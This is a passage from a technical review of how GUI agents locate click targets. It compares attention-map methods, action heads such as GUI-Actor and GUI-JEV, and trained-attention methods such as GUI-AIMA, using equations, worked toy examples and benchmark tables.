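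Trifuse builds the other two maps from the output of separate programs. For the second map, a text recogniser called PaddleOCR finds each piece of text on the screen, and Trifuse scores it by multiplying its similarity in meaning to the instruction by the recogniser's confidence. For the third, OmniParser detects and captions icons, and Trifuse scores them in the same way.

Trifuse then merges the maps with

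$$M_j = \frac{1}{2}\Big(a^{\text{attn}}_j a^{\text{ocr}}_j a^{\text{cap}}_j + \sum_{s} \mathbb{1}[a^s_j > \tau_s]\, W_{s,j}\, a^s_j\Big)$$

where a^s_j is the value of map s at patch j. The product is large only where all three maps agree. The sum keeps strong peaks, those above a threshold τ_s, even if only one map has them. The weight W depends on how much support a peak gets from the other two maps:

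$$W_{s,j} = 1 + 0.5\,(2c_{s,j} - 1), \qquad c_{s,j} = \sigma\Big(10 \cdot \frac{\sum_{s' \neq s} a^{s'}_j}{a^s_j} - 2\Big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An attention peak of 0.8 where each of the other maps has 0.1 gets a weight of about 1.12. The same peak with no support from the other maps gets about 0.62, so it still counts, but less. Finally, Trifuse crops a window around the best patch, half the width and half the height of the screenshot, enlarges it and repeats the whole process.

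| Map used (3B model) | ScreenSpot text | ScreenSpot icons | ScreenSpot, all | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised text only | 36.3% | 5.0% | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Icon captions only | 29.8% | 22.9% | 26.7% | 3.7% |
| Attention only | 66.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% | 8.0% |
| Simple average of the three | 78.5% | 43.4% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Trifuse | 89.9% | 70.5% | 81.1% | 18.9% |

Attention was the strongest single source, but combining the sources worked much better than using any one alone. How Trifuse combines the maps also matters, since a fixed mixture with 60% attention scored 58.0%, no better than attention alone. Choosing which heads to use had the largest effect. Averaging every head scored 10.2% on ScreenSpot, compared with 58.5% for the six heads with the lowest entropy. In TAG's model, averaging all the heads worked fairly well.

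The approach works less well on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the targets are tiny. The same 3B model scored 16.1% with written coordinates, twice its score with attention alone. Trifuse beat written coordinates only when it zoomed in for a second look, and scored 9.2% without that step. With a 7B model, it reached 86.2% on ScreenSpot and 29.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Ma and colleagues also replaced the general model with the 3B version of GUI-Actor, which is trained to click through an action head. Trifuse then raised the score on ScreenSpot from 86.5% to 89.5%, but added only half a point on ScreenSpot-Pro.

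Combining sources also weakens the link between the model's attention and the click. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the target was a mobile icon that attention and text recognition both missed and only the caption map marked. Trifuse clicked correctly, but it followed a peak from an icon detector rather than from the vision-language model's attention.

### Why maps and written coordinates disagree

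Li, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs*, measured the gap directly. They asked models "Where should I click if I want to…", followed by the instruction, and took attention from the instruction's last token. For each layer, they averaged attention across the heads and checked whether the point with the most attention lay inside the target's box. They scored the maps by the average success rate over layers, the success rate of one fixed layer per model, and the share of screenshots where at least one layer hit the target.

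| ScreenSpot | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-4B | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written coordinates | 9.59% | 4.95% | – |
| Average over layers | 9.30% | 10.13% | 1.58% |
| One fixed layer | 29.01% | 28.54% | 2.12% |
| Any layer | 47.56% | 46.78% | 24.92% |

The last row looks the most impressive but is the least informative, because it counts a success if any layer hits the target, and nobody could know which layer that is without already having the answer. This inflates the score. For SigLIP, a network that matches images with captions and can't write coordinates, the best fixed layer found 2% of targets, but counting a hit from any layer raised that to 25%. Twenty independent layers that each hit the target 1.58% of the time would reach 27% by the same count. Li, Shao and colleagues describe their procedure as a diagnostic, not an estimate of usable accuracy.

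The fixed layer is a fairer comparison, and it is still three times as accurate as the coordinates Gemma-3-12B writes. But that layer was chosen "empirically", and the average layer was no more accurate than the written coordinates. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the fixed layer found only 0.44% of targets.

The gap is wider on photographs. Kang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-13B's written boxes were right for 5.28% of the descriptions in RefCOCOg, a set with longer descriptions, while its localization heads were right for 84.3%. The researchers explain that such models have learned mainly to describe objects, not to state where they are. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) similarly found that, in question answering, its four models attended to the region with the answer about equally strongly whether their answer was right or wrong.

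Changing the form of the answer also suggests that writing coordinates is the weak point. Li, Shao and colleagues laid a grid of 64 numbered cells over the screenshot and asked the model which cells contained the target, then enlarged that area and asked again. On ScreenSpot, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro went from 15.62% to 92.85%. The second, closer look will have accounted for some of the gain, but the model could clearly locate most targets roughly. Agents trained on interfaces can have the same trouble. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) describes a model that correctly placed a "Notifications" entry in the left sidebar, between two other entries, but then wrote coordinates for a different place.

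The size of the gap depends heavily on how well researchers measure the written coordinates, though. Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-AIMA*, list much higher scores for the same open models than Ma and colleagues do:

| ScreenSpot-v2 | Written coordinates, per Ma and colleagues | Written coordinates, per Zhou and colleagues | Trifuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.0% | 80.9% | 82.6% |
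| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.6% | 88.8% | 86.9% |

Trifuse improves greatly on the first set of baselines, but against the second it only ties with the smaller model and does slightly worse with the larger one, even with two extra programs and a zoom. Neither paper explains why the baselines differ, though prompts or image sizes may be the cause. Training has also narrowed the gap, with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B reaching 92.1% on the same test by writing coordinates. So attention can indicate the right location when the written answer is wrong, but this was most striking in models that had learned little about writing positions or were given screens of an unfamiliar shape.

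### Whether head selection flatters the maps

Someone who tries enough combinations of a thousand heads, dozens of layers and an adjustable threshold will find a map that marks the targets by chance. This could happen with the methods above. Xu and colleagues chose ten heads and a threshold of 0.5 because accuracy peaked there, and keeping only one head or all 1,024 gave worse results. Trifuse has many more settings, and Ma and colleagues admit that its performance is sensitive to them.

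Some heads do mark what the text refers to, so this is only a limited objection to the location claim. TAG's two settings can't account for the whole rise from 40.3% to 88.3% on mobile text, because the map reached 71.8% before any heads were selected. The objection applies even less to Kang and colleagues' procedure, which ranks heads on photographs from the training set without consulting the correct boxes, then keeps the same three heads for all test images. They also got the same top heads when they varied the cut-offs.

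The objection is stronger when someone uses the selected maps to explain how the model reaches its answer, because a different selection rule may pick different heads. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested how stable such selections are. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by attention to a known target and took the top 100, varying one factor at a time. Selections from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. Switching from comic strips to photographs kept a median of 84, but changing the type of question kept only 55, and changing which tokens' attention they read kept 49. Which heads count as "the heads that look at the target" therefore depends on the type of question and the tokens chosen.

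Kadir and Sonntag then tested whether the selected heads affect answers, using sets of random heads from the same layers as a control. When they forced heads to attend to one of four pictures in a grid, none of their twelve selected sets shifted the answer more reliably than random sets did. The effects of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. This weakens the evidence from the comic-strip experiment with gaze heads described earlier, which, as Kadir and Sonntag note, compared its heads with only one random set. The tasks and measures differ, so the earlier result may still hold for comics, but one random set is too few to show that the chosen heads have more effect than random ones.

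Blocking heads gave clearer results. Kadir and Sonntag stopped each of twelve selected sets of heads from attending to a photograph, and compared the effect with that of blocking 250 random sets. Blocking two of the selected sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, while blocking random sets had almost no effect. Both sets were selected using requests such as "Find the truck", with attention measured from the words of the request. No set selected using attention from the last token of the prompt beat its random controls. Kang and colleagues had used the last token, though in other models.

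Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* that no one had causally tested the localization heads, and they ran such a test. They had eleven models write boxes around described objects and compared several rules for choosing heads. The heads that mattered most were those that attended to the target while the model was writing its answer. Blocking the top 20 of these lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while blocking 20 random heads did little. With the top 20 blocked, the models still wrote properly formatted boxes, but in the wrong places. Blocking localization heads instead did less damage in the four models where the researchers compared the two.

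The two papers disagree about which tokens to read attention from. Kadir and Sonntag favour the request, while Park and colleagues favour the answer. This may be because Park and colleagues' task is to write a box, which requires the model to consult the target's position as it produces the digits. Kadir and Sonntag's multiple-choice questions about photographs don't require this. Park and colleagues' setting is therefore the closer match for an agent that writes coordinates, and in that setting the most important heads act at a stage when the target has usually been named.

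A large drop in accuracy after switching off a set of heads doesn't show that those heads serve only one task. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that switching off the heads most important for classifying objects also badly damaged localization, although few of them were among the heads most important for localization.

### What reading the maps costs

Fast implementations of attention save a great deal of memory by computing the weights in small blocks and discarding them after use. For a screenshot with 2,600 visual tokens, the attention weights between those tokens form a table of nearly seven million numbers per head, or more than five billion across the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A method that uses attention to choose where to click needs only the rows for a few text tokens, about two million numbers per text token across all heads.

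Zhou and colleagues measured the difference on OSWorld-G. Their 3B model, which they trained to place clicks through the attention of one special token, ran on a single NVIDIA A6000 graphics card:

| Method | Time per click | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Map, recomputing only the necessary rows | 778.5 ms | 10.69 GB |
| Map, computing all attention in full | 4,548.1 ms | 24.75 GB |
| Written coordinates | 1,135.3 ms | 8.39 GB |

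Partial extraction was faster than writing coordinates because the model generates fewer tokens, but it used about 27% more memory. This model writes only a short marker before it clicks, whereas TAG's has to write a description, so TAG saved less time. On ScreenSpot's desktop screens, TAG took 1.04 seconds per click, compared with 1.10 for written boxes. Full extraction took almost six times as long as partial. Inspecting every head at every token, for example to look for signs of a choice before the model names its target, would take close to that long.

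## Action heads that select screen patches instead of writing coordinates

An action head is a module that developers add to a model and train to score every screen patch, so the agent can click where the score is highest. Methods that use an existing model's attention instead have to find the few heads, among hundreds, that mark the target. Some action heads score a list of marked elements rather than patches. Most recent designs borrow from GUI-Actor, which appeared in June 2025, or use it as a baseline.

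### The case against written coordinates

*GUI-Actor* makes three objections to coordinate generation. The first is that the digits are only weakly linked to the image. Training rewards the model for producing the text "0.93", and the model has to learn from examples alone that this text means a strip near the right edge. The paper argues that this takes a lot of data and leads to errors.

Another problem with writing coordinates is that a button has many valid click points, but a training example usually names one. If the model writes a different point inside the same button, the loss goes up even though the click would have worked. Digits also represent distance poorly. On a screen 1920 pixels wide, 0.899 and 0.901 are about four pixels apart, but every digit after the decimal point is different.

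The last objection is the mismatch, mentioned earlier, between exact positions and coarse patches.

Some agents write the four sides of the target's box, which at least describes the whole area where a click is valid. *GUI-Actor* argues that these are still numbers in a string of text, with no direct connection to the visual features. All three objections are about how hard it is to learn to write positions. They don't rule out that a model could learn it with enough training.

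### How GUI-Actor scores the patches

GUI-Actor generates three special tokens in place of the x and y coordinates that other agents write: a start marker, a token called ACTOR and an end marker. The ACTOR token comes after the screenshot, the instruction and anything the model has already written, so it can draw on all of them. The action head takes h_ACTOR, this token's vector from the last layer of the language model.

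The head's other input is the set of patch features v_1 to v_M from the vision encoder, as they are before the language model processes them. A new self-attention layer lets the patches exchange information, so that the two halves of a wide button, for example, can end up with similar vectors. Two small networks, MLP_T and MLP_V, then project the ACTOR vector and the patch vectors into a shared space:

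$$\tilde v_1,\dots,\tilde v_M = \mathrm{SelfAttn}(v_1,\dots,v_M), \qquad z = \mathrm{MLP}_T(h_{\text{ACTOR}}), \qquad z_i = \mathrm{MLP}_V(\tilde v_i)$$

The head then computes a softmax weight a_i for each patch with the same formula as an ordinary attention head, using z as the query and the vectors z_i as the keys. The weights add up to one across the screenshot and form the map that determines where the agent clicks, although GUI-Actor can also propose several regions and have a second model, a verifier, check them.

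### The training loss on a small grid

Training needs a target for these weights. GUI-Actor sets y_i to 1 for every patch that the labelled box touches, however slightly, and to 0 for every other patch. It then shares the target weight equally among the patches marked 1:

$$p_i = \frac{y_i}{\sum_j y_j}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{a_i}$$

The paper adds a tiny constant to the first denominator to avoid division by zero. The loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights a are from the target p and is zero when they match. Training adds this loss to the usual next-token prediction loss.

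Take a corner of the toy shop page that is four patches wide and three high. The cart icon's box runs from pixel 40 to pixel 64 across and from 30 to 54 down. It touches two patches in the middle row, so each of those gets a target of 0.5 and the other ten get 0. A wish-list icon sits in the next patch to the right. Three possible maps give these losses, using natural logarithms:

| Map | Left cart patch | Right cart patch | Wish-list patch | All others | Loss | Brightest patch |
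|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | Cart (tie) |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.51 | Wish list |
| C | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.54 | Cart |

Patches with a target of 0 add nothing to the sum directly, but any weight on them leaves less for the two cart patches.

Map B has a much lower loss than map C, but B leads to a click on the wish list and C to a click on the cart. The loss rewards covering the whole element, whereas the click depends on a single peak. In *PixelOne*, Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a head that picks a patch and then a pixel within it. They replaced a loss on the total weight inside the target with one that pushes target pixels above all non-target pixels in the patch. ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy rose by 4.1 points, although the average weight inside the target hardly changed (77.4% to 76.8%).

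Because the shares are equal, low weights spread over many patches may just mean that the target is large. A typical ScreenSpot target covers more than fifty patches on a 1920 by 1080 screen, so a perfectly trained head would give each of them less than 2% of the weight.

The patches are also coarse. The right-hand cart patch counts as fully correct, but its centre is at pixel 70, six pixels beyond the edge of the icon, so a click there would miss. When GUI-Actor checks candidates, it also includes the weighted centre of touching patches. With equal weights, that point would be inside the icon, at pixel 56 across and 42 down. According to the paper, icons smaller than about 10 by 10 pixels remain difficult.

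### Results on the same training data

To isolate the effect of the action head, GUI-Actor's developers trained two coordinate-writing models with code from Aguvis, an earlier agent. These two models and GUI-Actor all started from Qwen2-VL-7B and trained for one pass over the same data, about a million screenshots with 9.6 million labelled elements.

| Output | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-Pro | CAD programs in ScreenSpot-Pro |
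|---|---|---|---|
| Written box | 84.4% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
| Written point | 85.1% | 15.6% | 3.8% |
| GUI-Actor | 88.3% | 40.7% | 29.5% |

The gap is small on ordinary screens and very large on professional ones, whose high resolution and tiny targets differ most from the training data. Writing a box instead of a point didn't help, which suggests that the ambiguity of single points was not the main problem.

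The 15.6% is a weak baseline, though. The coordinate-writing models' accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro peaked early in training and then fell steadily, so their final scores are below their best. Other developers had already trained the same Qwen2-VL-7B to write coordinates more accurately. UGround-V1 scored 31.1%, and UI-TARS, which had more data and a longer training process, scored 35.7%. GUI-Actor led UI-TARS by five points, compared with twenty-five over the baseline.

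A very small test on live software also favored GUI-Actor. With GPT-4o as planner, GUI-Actor completed six of 49 Windows tasks (12.2%), and the model that writes coordinates completed two (4.0%).

### A new head on a frozen model

In another experiment, the developers kept the original parameters of Qwen2-VL-7B fixed and trained only the action head and the special tokens, which have 103 million parameters. This version scored 22.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 73.5% on ScreenSpot, compared with 1.6% and 55.3% for the original model, which wrote coordinates without further training.

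*GUI-Actor* infers that the original model already had a strong perceptual understanding of interfaces, and that training it to write coordinates may mostly teach it to map screen locations to numbers. The design supports at least part of this inference, because the head gets all its information about the instruction from one vector, h_ACTOR, which the frozen layers compute. If that vector didn't already carry something about what to look for, the head couldn't select different elements for different instructions on the same screen.

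It is less clear how much of the accuracy comes from the frozen model, because a head with 103 million parameters and a million training screenshots can learn a good deal about interfaces on its own, such as where close buttons tend to be. Training the same head on a network with random weights would test this, since any remaining accuracy would come from the head. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since the frozen 2-billion-parameter version, with a head of only 19 million parameters, scored 25.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter version.

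In the experiment, a trained head could extract the location of many targets from the frozen features, but the original model may not have relied on that information when it wrote coordinates. Full training also added almost 18 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the frozen features were far from sufficient.

### What an action head's map records

GUI-Actor computes what its developers call an attention map by comparing the ACTOR token's state after the final layer with features from the vision encoder. The equations look like those of an ordinary attention head, but GUI-Actor computes the map after all the attention heads inside the language model have run, and the map includes none of their weights. Zhou and colleagues draw the same distinction between this added module and their own method, which trains the attention inside the model.

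GUI-Actor's method of choosing where to click most closely resembles the last step of text generation. To choose the next word, a language model compares its final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. GUI-Actor does this with screen patches instead of tokens, so its map is an output distribution over places to click.

The action head uses its weights only to rank the patches. An ordinary attention head also uses its weights to mix value vectors and pass information to later layers, but the action head has no value vectors and is the last part of the model.

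If the instruction is "delete the most expensive item in the basket", the model has to compare the prices, so its internal attention probably draws on all of them. A good action head would give nearly all its weight to one delete button and almost none to the prices. Someone who read the action head's map as a record of the model's internal attention would wrongly conclude that the model had not used the prices.

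A second bright patch, such as the text link's, may appear because similar elements can have similar patch vectors, not because the model deliberated. GUI-Actor's vision encoder processes the screenshot without the instruction, so the patch vectors are the same for every instruction and only z changes.

When the attention map itself decides the click, setting the icon's weight to zero always moves the click, so that test can't show why the icon scored highest. To find out, we would have to change something earlier, inside the language model or the vision encoder.

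The way researchers draw these maps can also make them harder to interpret. GUI-Actor's published drawing code rescales the weights so that the weakest patch becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1, then smooths between patches. The top patch therefore looks equally bright whether its weight is 0.05 or 0.95.

### GUI-JEV: a patch, then a cell within it

*GUI-JEV* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) adapted this idea to an agent that writes no text before it acts. The model is built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. In one pass it predicts up to four actions, each from its own special token at the end of the input. Separate heads choose the type of action and settings such as the mouse button, while a shared pointer chooses a patch.

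For slot i with state q_i and patch j with state k_j, the pointer normalises both states, projects them to vectors of length 512 (marked with bars), and computes

$$p_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{\bar q_i \cdot \bar k_j}{\sqrt{512}}\right), \qquad j_i^{*} = \arg\max_j p_{ij}$$

A second head takes the slot's state and the chosen patch's state and picks one of 64 cells, arranged in an 8 by 8 grid within the patch. If the patch is in column c and row r of a grid G_w wide and G_h high, and the cell is in column u and row v, all counted from zero, the click is at

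$$x = \frac{c + (u + \tfrac12)/8}{G_w}, \qquad y = \frac{r + (v + \tfrac12)/8}{G_h}$$

In this model, a patch covers 32 by 32 pixels, so each cell is four pixels wide. In a processed screenshot of 60 by 34 patches, the cart icon is in the patch at column 55, row 1. If the second head picks the cell at column 6, row 5 within that patch, then x = 55.8125 / 60 ≈ 0.93 and y = 1.6875 / 34 ≈ 0.05. The agent at the start wrote out this same position digit by digit.

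The pointer compares each slot with the language model's states for the patches, whereas GUI-Actor uses the vision encoder's features. Dong and colleagues list the instruction before the current screenshot. If the input follows that order, the patch states can already reflect the instruction. The result is still an output distribution, because the pointer uses these states after the language model has finished computing them.

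GUI-JEV also uses a different training target, which is spread over the labelled patch and its eight neighbours in a bell shape with a standard deviation of one patch. The labelled patch gets about 20% of the weight, each neighbour beside, above or below it about 12%, and each corner about 8%. Even a model that matched this target perfectly would therefore produce somewhat blurred output.

Training had three stages: locating targets, general computer use, and tasks that need no typing. The table compares the scores after each stage with those of two models that write coordinates. OSWorld-Verified measures completed desktop tasks rather than single clicks.

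| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, written coordinates | 95.20% | 67.40% | 64.50% | 39.10% |
| GUI-JEV, stage 1 | 94.65% | 57.24% | 68.26% | – |
| GUI-JEV, stage 2 | 97.56% | 75.77% | 72.16% | 61.22% |
| GUI-JEV, stage 3 | 97.72% | 79.95% | 75.58% | 62.33% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, written coordinates | 92.77% | 73.43% | 77.48% | 77.84% |

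After the first training stage, which used about two million examples, the pointer scored ten points lower on ScreenSpot-Pro than the base model writing coordinates. It took the lead only in the later stages, which used the same pointer and grid. The final scores therefore don't separate the head's contribution from that of the extra training. The speed gain is easier to attribute to the design. GUI-JEV took 0.49 seconds per ScreenSpot-Pro target, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, which scored 74.89%, took 2.93 seconds.

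GUI-JEV beats Qwen3.8-Max by 6.5 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but finishes far fewer tasks on OSWorld-Verified, even with GPT-5.6 Sol supplying any text it needed to type. On 129 tasks that require no typing, GUI-JEV completed 48.84%, compared with 78.29% for Qwen3.8-Max. Much of that gap must come from deciding what to do, because GUI-JEV is good at finding named elements.

Unusually, GUI-JEV doesn't name the target element in a written thought before the pointer runs, so the model has to choose the target and locate it in the same pass. The pointer's distribution reflects both steps together, so it doesn't show target choice separately from location.

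### Other heads, and models that still write coordinates

Several other 2026 designs also select a patch and then refine the position. *MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses three special tokens in a row. The first selects a patch of 28 by 28 pixels, the second selects a quarter of that patch, and the third selects one of nine points in that quarter, which gives a precision of about 4.7 pixels. MolmoPoint's softmax also includes a "no more points" option. GUI-Actor's softmax has no such option, so its weights over the patches add up to one even when the target isn't on the screen.

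Clark and colleagues also gave the models more image tiles than in training. The versions that wrote coordinates fell below 10%, while those that selected patches rose slightly, from 60.2% to 61.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. This fits the earlier finding that written coordinates failed on screenshots of unfamiliar shapes while attention still marked the target.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding*, trained a GUI-Actor-style head and a coordinate-writing version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 100,000 examples, with three random seeds each. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Seg2Click*, reproduced GUI-Actor on the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. With the original experiment and MolmoPoint, that makes four comparisons in which both versions had the same base model, or close variants of it, and the same interface data:

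| Comparison | ScreenSpot-v2, written | ScreenSpot-v2, patch head | ScreenSpot-Pro, written | ScreenSpot-Pro, patch head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GUI-Actor*, 7B | 87.0% | 89.5% | 15.6% | 40.7% |
| Clark and colleagues, 8B | 88.8% | 93.4% | 52.3% | 60.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, 7B | 90.0% | 90.4% | 46.3% | 53.2% |
| Wang and Huang, 0.8B | 88.9% | 89.5% | 42.8% | 39.4% |

Patch heads usually outperform written coordinates, but the other margins are all much smaller than the original one, and in the last comparison written coordinates did better on ScreenSpot-Pro. On OSWorld-G-Refine, Wu and colleagues found almost no difference (59.6% written, 59.3% with the head). One likely reason for the smaller margins is that base models have become better at writing coordinates. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 1.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro before any extra training, whereas Tian and colleagues measured 55.0% for Qwen3.5-4B.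 A new head has to learn from scratch to locate targets, which a model like Qwen3.5-4B can already do in text.

Coarse patches are another possible reason. Wang and Huang's own head predicts a score for each pixel and clicks the centre of the largest region it marks. It scored 44.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, ahead of both alternatives, though its lead over written coordinates was only 24 clicks out of 1,581. The choice of features made little difference to the head's accuracy, even though it changes what information about the instruction the patch vectors can carry. The head scored 42.4% with the vision encoder's features alone, 43.5% with the language model's patch states, and 44.3% with both.

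The full system by Wu and colleagues is a partial exception to the rule that an action head's map comes after all the model's computation. It produces four maps in succession. After each of the first three, it uses the map to compute a weighted average of the visual tokens, which it feeds back into the language model. This raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy from 53.2% to 56.3%. Replacing those three maps with ones centred on the opposite part of the screen lowered accuracy by 4.7 to 14.2 points across five benchmarks, so the early maps do influence the click. They typically narrow from the whole screen to a group of elements and then to the target, but the researchers trained the model to follow that sequence, so it isn't evidence that models search this way on their own.

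The best models that write coordinates are about as accurate as those with action heads. In Tian and colleagues' tests, the largest PixelOne model and UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes its coordinates, both scored 72.04% on ScreenSpot-Pro. UI-Venus-2 was slightly ahead on average over four benchmarks (84.96% against 83.77%), while PixelOne was faster, at 0.43 seconds per click against 0.58. Clark and colleagues list several models that scored above their own model's 60.2%, including two that write coordinates, UI-Venus-1.5-8B at 68.4% and MAI-UI-8B at 65.8%. They suggest that these two benefit from large private datasets and more elaborate training that includes reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra scored well above all of these models, at about 93% in *GroundAnything*.

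Finer grids can correct only some of the remaining errors. Tian and colleagues found that one version of PixelOne chose a patch containing part of the target for 1,075 of the 1,581 targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, but picked a wrong pixel within the patch in 185 of those cases. The other 506 misses, nearly three-quarters of the total, were clicks in the wrong patch.

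## Training a model's own attention to mark the target

An action head like GUI-Actor's has to learn from scratch how to match an instruction with patches of the screen. The attention heads inside the model already do some of this matching, and a few of them mark the right element without training on interfaces. Used as they are, these heads are less accurate than trained methods, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their Trifuse paper. Other researchers have therefore trained the attention itself, by giving the model a box around each target and penalising attention maps that miss it.

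### GUI-AIMA: one token that gathers the map

The simplest way to train a model's attention to mark the target is to average the attention maps of every instruction token in every head and train that average. In GUI-AIMA, released in November 2025 and revised in 2026, Zhou and colleagues see two problems with this method. It is hard to decide how much weight each token should get, and forcing ordinary words to attend to click targets can impair the model's other uses of those words.

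GUI-AIMA instead adds a new token, the anchor, after the screenshot and the instruction, and applies the training loss to the anchor's attention only. From that position, the anchor can draw on both the image and the words. Every head then has a map of its own from the anchor to the patches, and GUI-AIMA adds them together:

$$\hat a_i = \sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\, A^{l,h}_{\text{anchor},\,i}$$

Here A is the weight from the anchor to patch i in head h of layer l, and w is how much that head counts. (The paper also divides by the number of heads, which makes no difference once the map is rescaled to add up to one.)

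To set the head weights, GUI-AIMA looks for the instruction token whose vectors are most similar to those of the patches, summed over all layers and patches. A head counts for more if this token, q*, gives more of its attention to the image in that head:

$$q^{*} = \arg\max_{q} \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \cos\big(h^{l}_{q}, h^{l}_{i}\big), \qquad u_{l,h} = \sum_i A^{l,h}_{q^{*},\,i}, \qquad w_{l,h} = \frac{e^{u_{l,h}}}{\sum_{l',h'} e^{u_{l',h'}}}$$

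Suppose the model had only two heads. In the first, q* gives 0.8 of its attention to the image, and in the second 0.1, so the head weights are 0.67 and 0.33. In the first head, the anchor gives 0.40 to the cart icon and 0.20 to the text link. In the second, it gives them 0.05 and 0.15. After rescaling, the combined map gives the icon 0.61 and the link 0.39. With equal head weights, the split would be 0.56 to 0.44.

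The effect is mild because u is a share of attention and can't exceed 1, so no head can count for more than about 2.7 times as much as another. The training-free methods kept three, six or ten heads and discarded the rest, whereas GUI-AIMA averages over all of them and tilts the average. (A head still contributes almost nothing if the anchor barely attends to the image there.)

Unlike an action head's map, the anchor's attention is also part of the model's own computation. The information the anchor collects from the patches in one layer changes its query in the next, so attention in early layers can affect where later layers attend. Summing the attention across layers hides that sequence.

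### Labels that favour the centre

GUI-Actor's original labels give an equal share to every patch the target's box touches. GUI-AIMA gives more to patches that overlap the box well and lie near its centre:

$$p_i \propto \mathrm{IoU}(i, b)\cdot \mathcal{N}(\mu_i;\, \mu_b, \Sigma_b), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{\hat a_i}$$

IoU (intersection over union) is the area shared by the patch and the box b, divided by the total area they cover. The second factor is a Gaussian over the distance between their centres, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the box's width horizontally and 0.8 times its height vertically. The loss is the same divergence that GUI-Actor uses, with the label p and the attention map each rescaled to sum to one.

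In the small grid used earlier, the cart icon's box touched two patches, and each got a label of 0.5. Under the new rule, the left patch gets 0.76 and the right patch 0.24. This is sensible because a click at the centre of the right patch would miss the icon.

### The comparison on 45,000 examples

To compare these designs, Zhou and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same 45,000 examples.

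| Method | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor | 87.42% | 35.99% |
| Plain attention from all instruction tokens | 86.87% | 37.51% |
| Anchor, all heads equal | 88.92% | 40.23% |
| Anchor, heads weighted by all instruction tokens | 88.44% | 37.63% |
| Anchor, heads weighted by q* | 89.39% | 42.13% |
| The same with centre-weighted labels | 89.54% | 43.39% |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the anchor accounts for 2.7 points of the improvement over plain attention, the head weights for 1.9 and the labels for 1.3. The labels' share is 20 clicks out of 1,581. Weighting the heads by all the instruction's tokens gave worse results than not weighting them.

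The comparison with GUI-Actor is a little unfair because only GUI-AIMA had the better labels. When Zhou and colleagues gave GUI-Actor the same kind of labels, its score rose from 37.63% to 42.76%, still seven points below the full GUI-AIMA's 49.78%. Researchers at Amazon later trained both designs on GUI-AIMA's data recipe and found a gap of the same size.

A likely reason is that GUI-Actor's new module needs more training examples to work well. The 3B version of GUI-Actor reached 42.2% after training on millions of labelled elements, while GUI-AIMA reached 49.8% with 259,000. The two datasets differ in more than size, though. GUI-AIMA's score comes from a single pass over the screenshot, and a second, zoomed-in pass raises it.

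### The token that sets the weights

In the examples that Zhou and colleagues plot, q*, the token most similar to the image, tends to be the marker that closes the user's turn rather than a word such as "cart". This marker is a formatting token with no meaning of its own. When they ranked tokens by attention instead of similarity, the top token was sometimes a word like "this".

The model may still have used the word "cart", because the closing marker comes after the instruction and its vector may summarize everything before it. In the trained model, the marker's pattern of attention across the heads is also closer to the anchor's than that of any other instruction token. The marker seems to stand in for the anchor, whose own vector is random when training starts and would give poor weights.

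Zhou and colleagues describe the heads that their rule favours as "semantic", and their main evidence is that favouring them improves accuracy. But the rule measures how much image information a head carries to the end of the prompt, not how well it connects a word with a picture. A bright patch over the cart icon therefore doesn't show that the model matched the word "cart" with that patch. Only changing the instruction, as in the earlier check, would show whether the word mattered.

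### V2P: background leaks and clicks at the edge

*V2P* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes what the map learns in a similar way, but in GUI-Actor's action head rather than in attention inside the model. The paper identifies two common faults in GUI-Actor's heat maps. Background patches, especially ones that resemble the target, often received enough weight to weaken or move the peak. Clicks also drifted towards the edges of elements, because labels that treat the whole box alike don't train the model to favour the middle.

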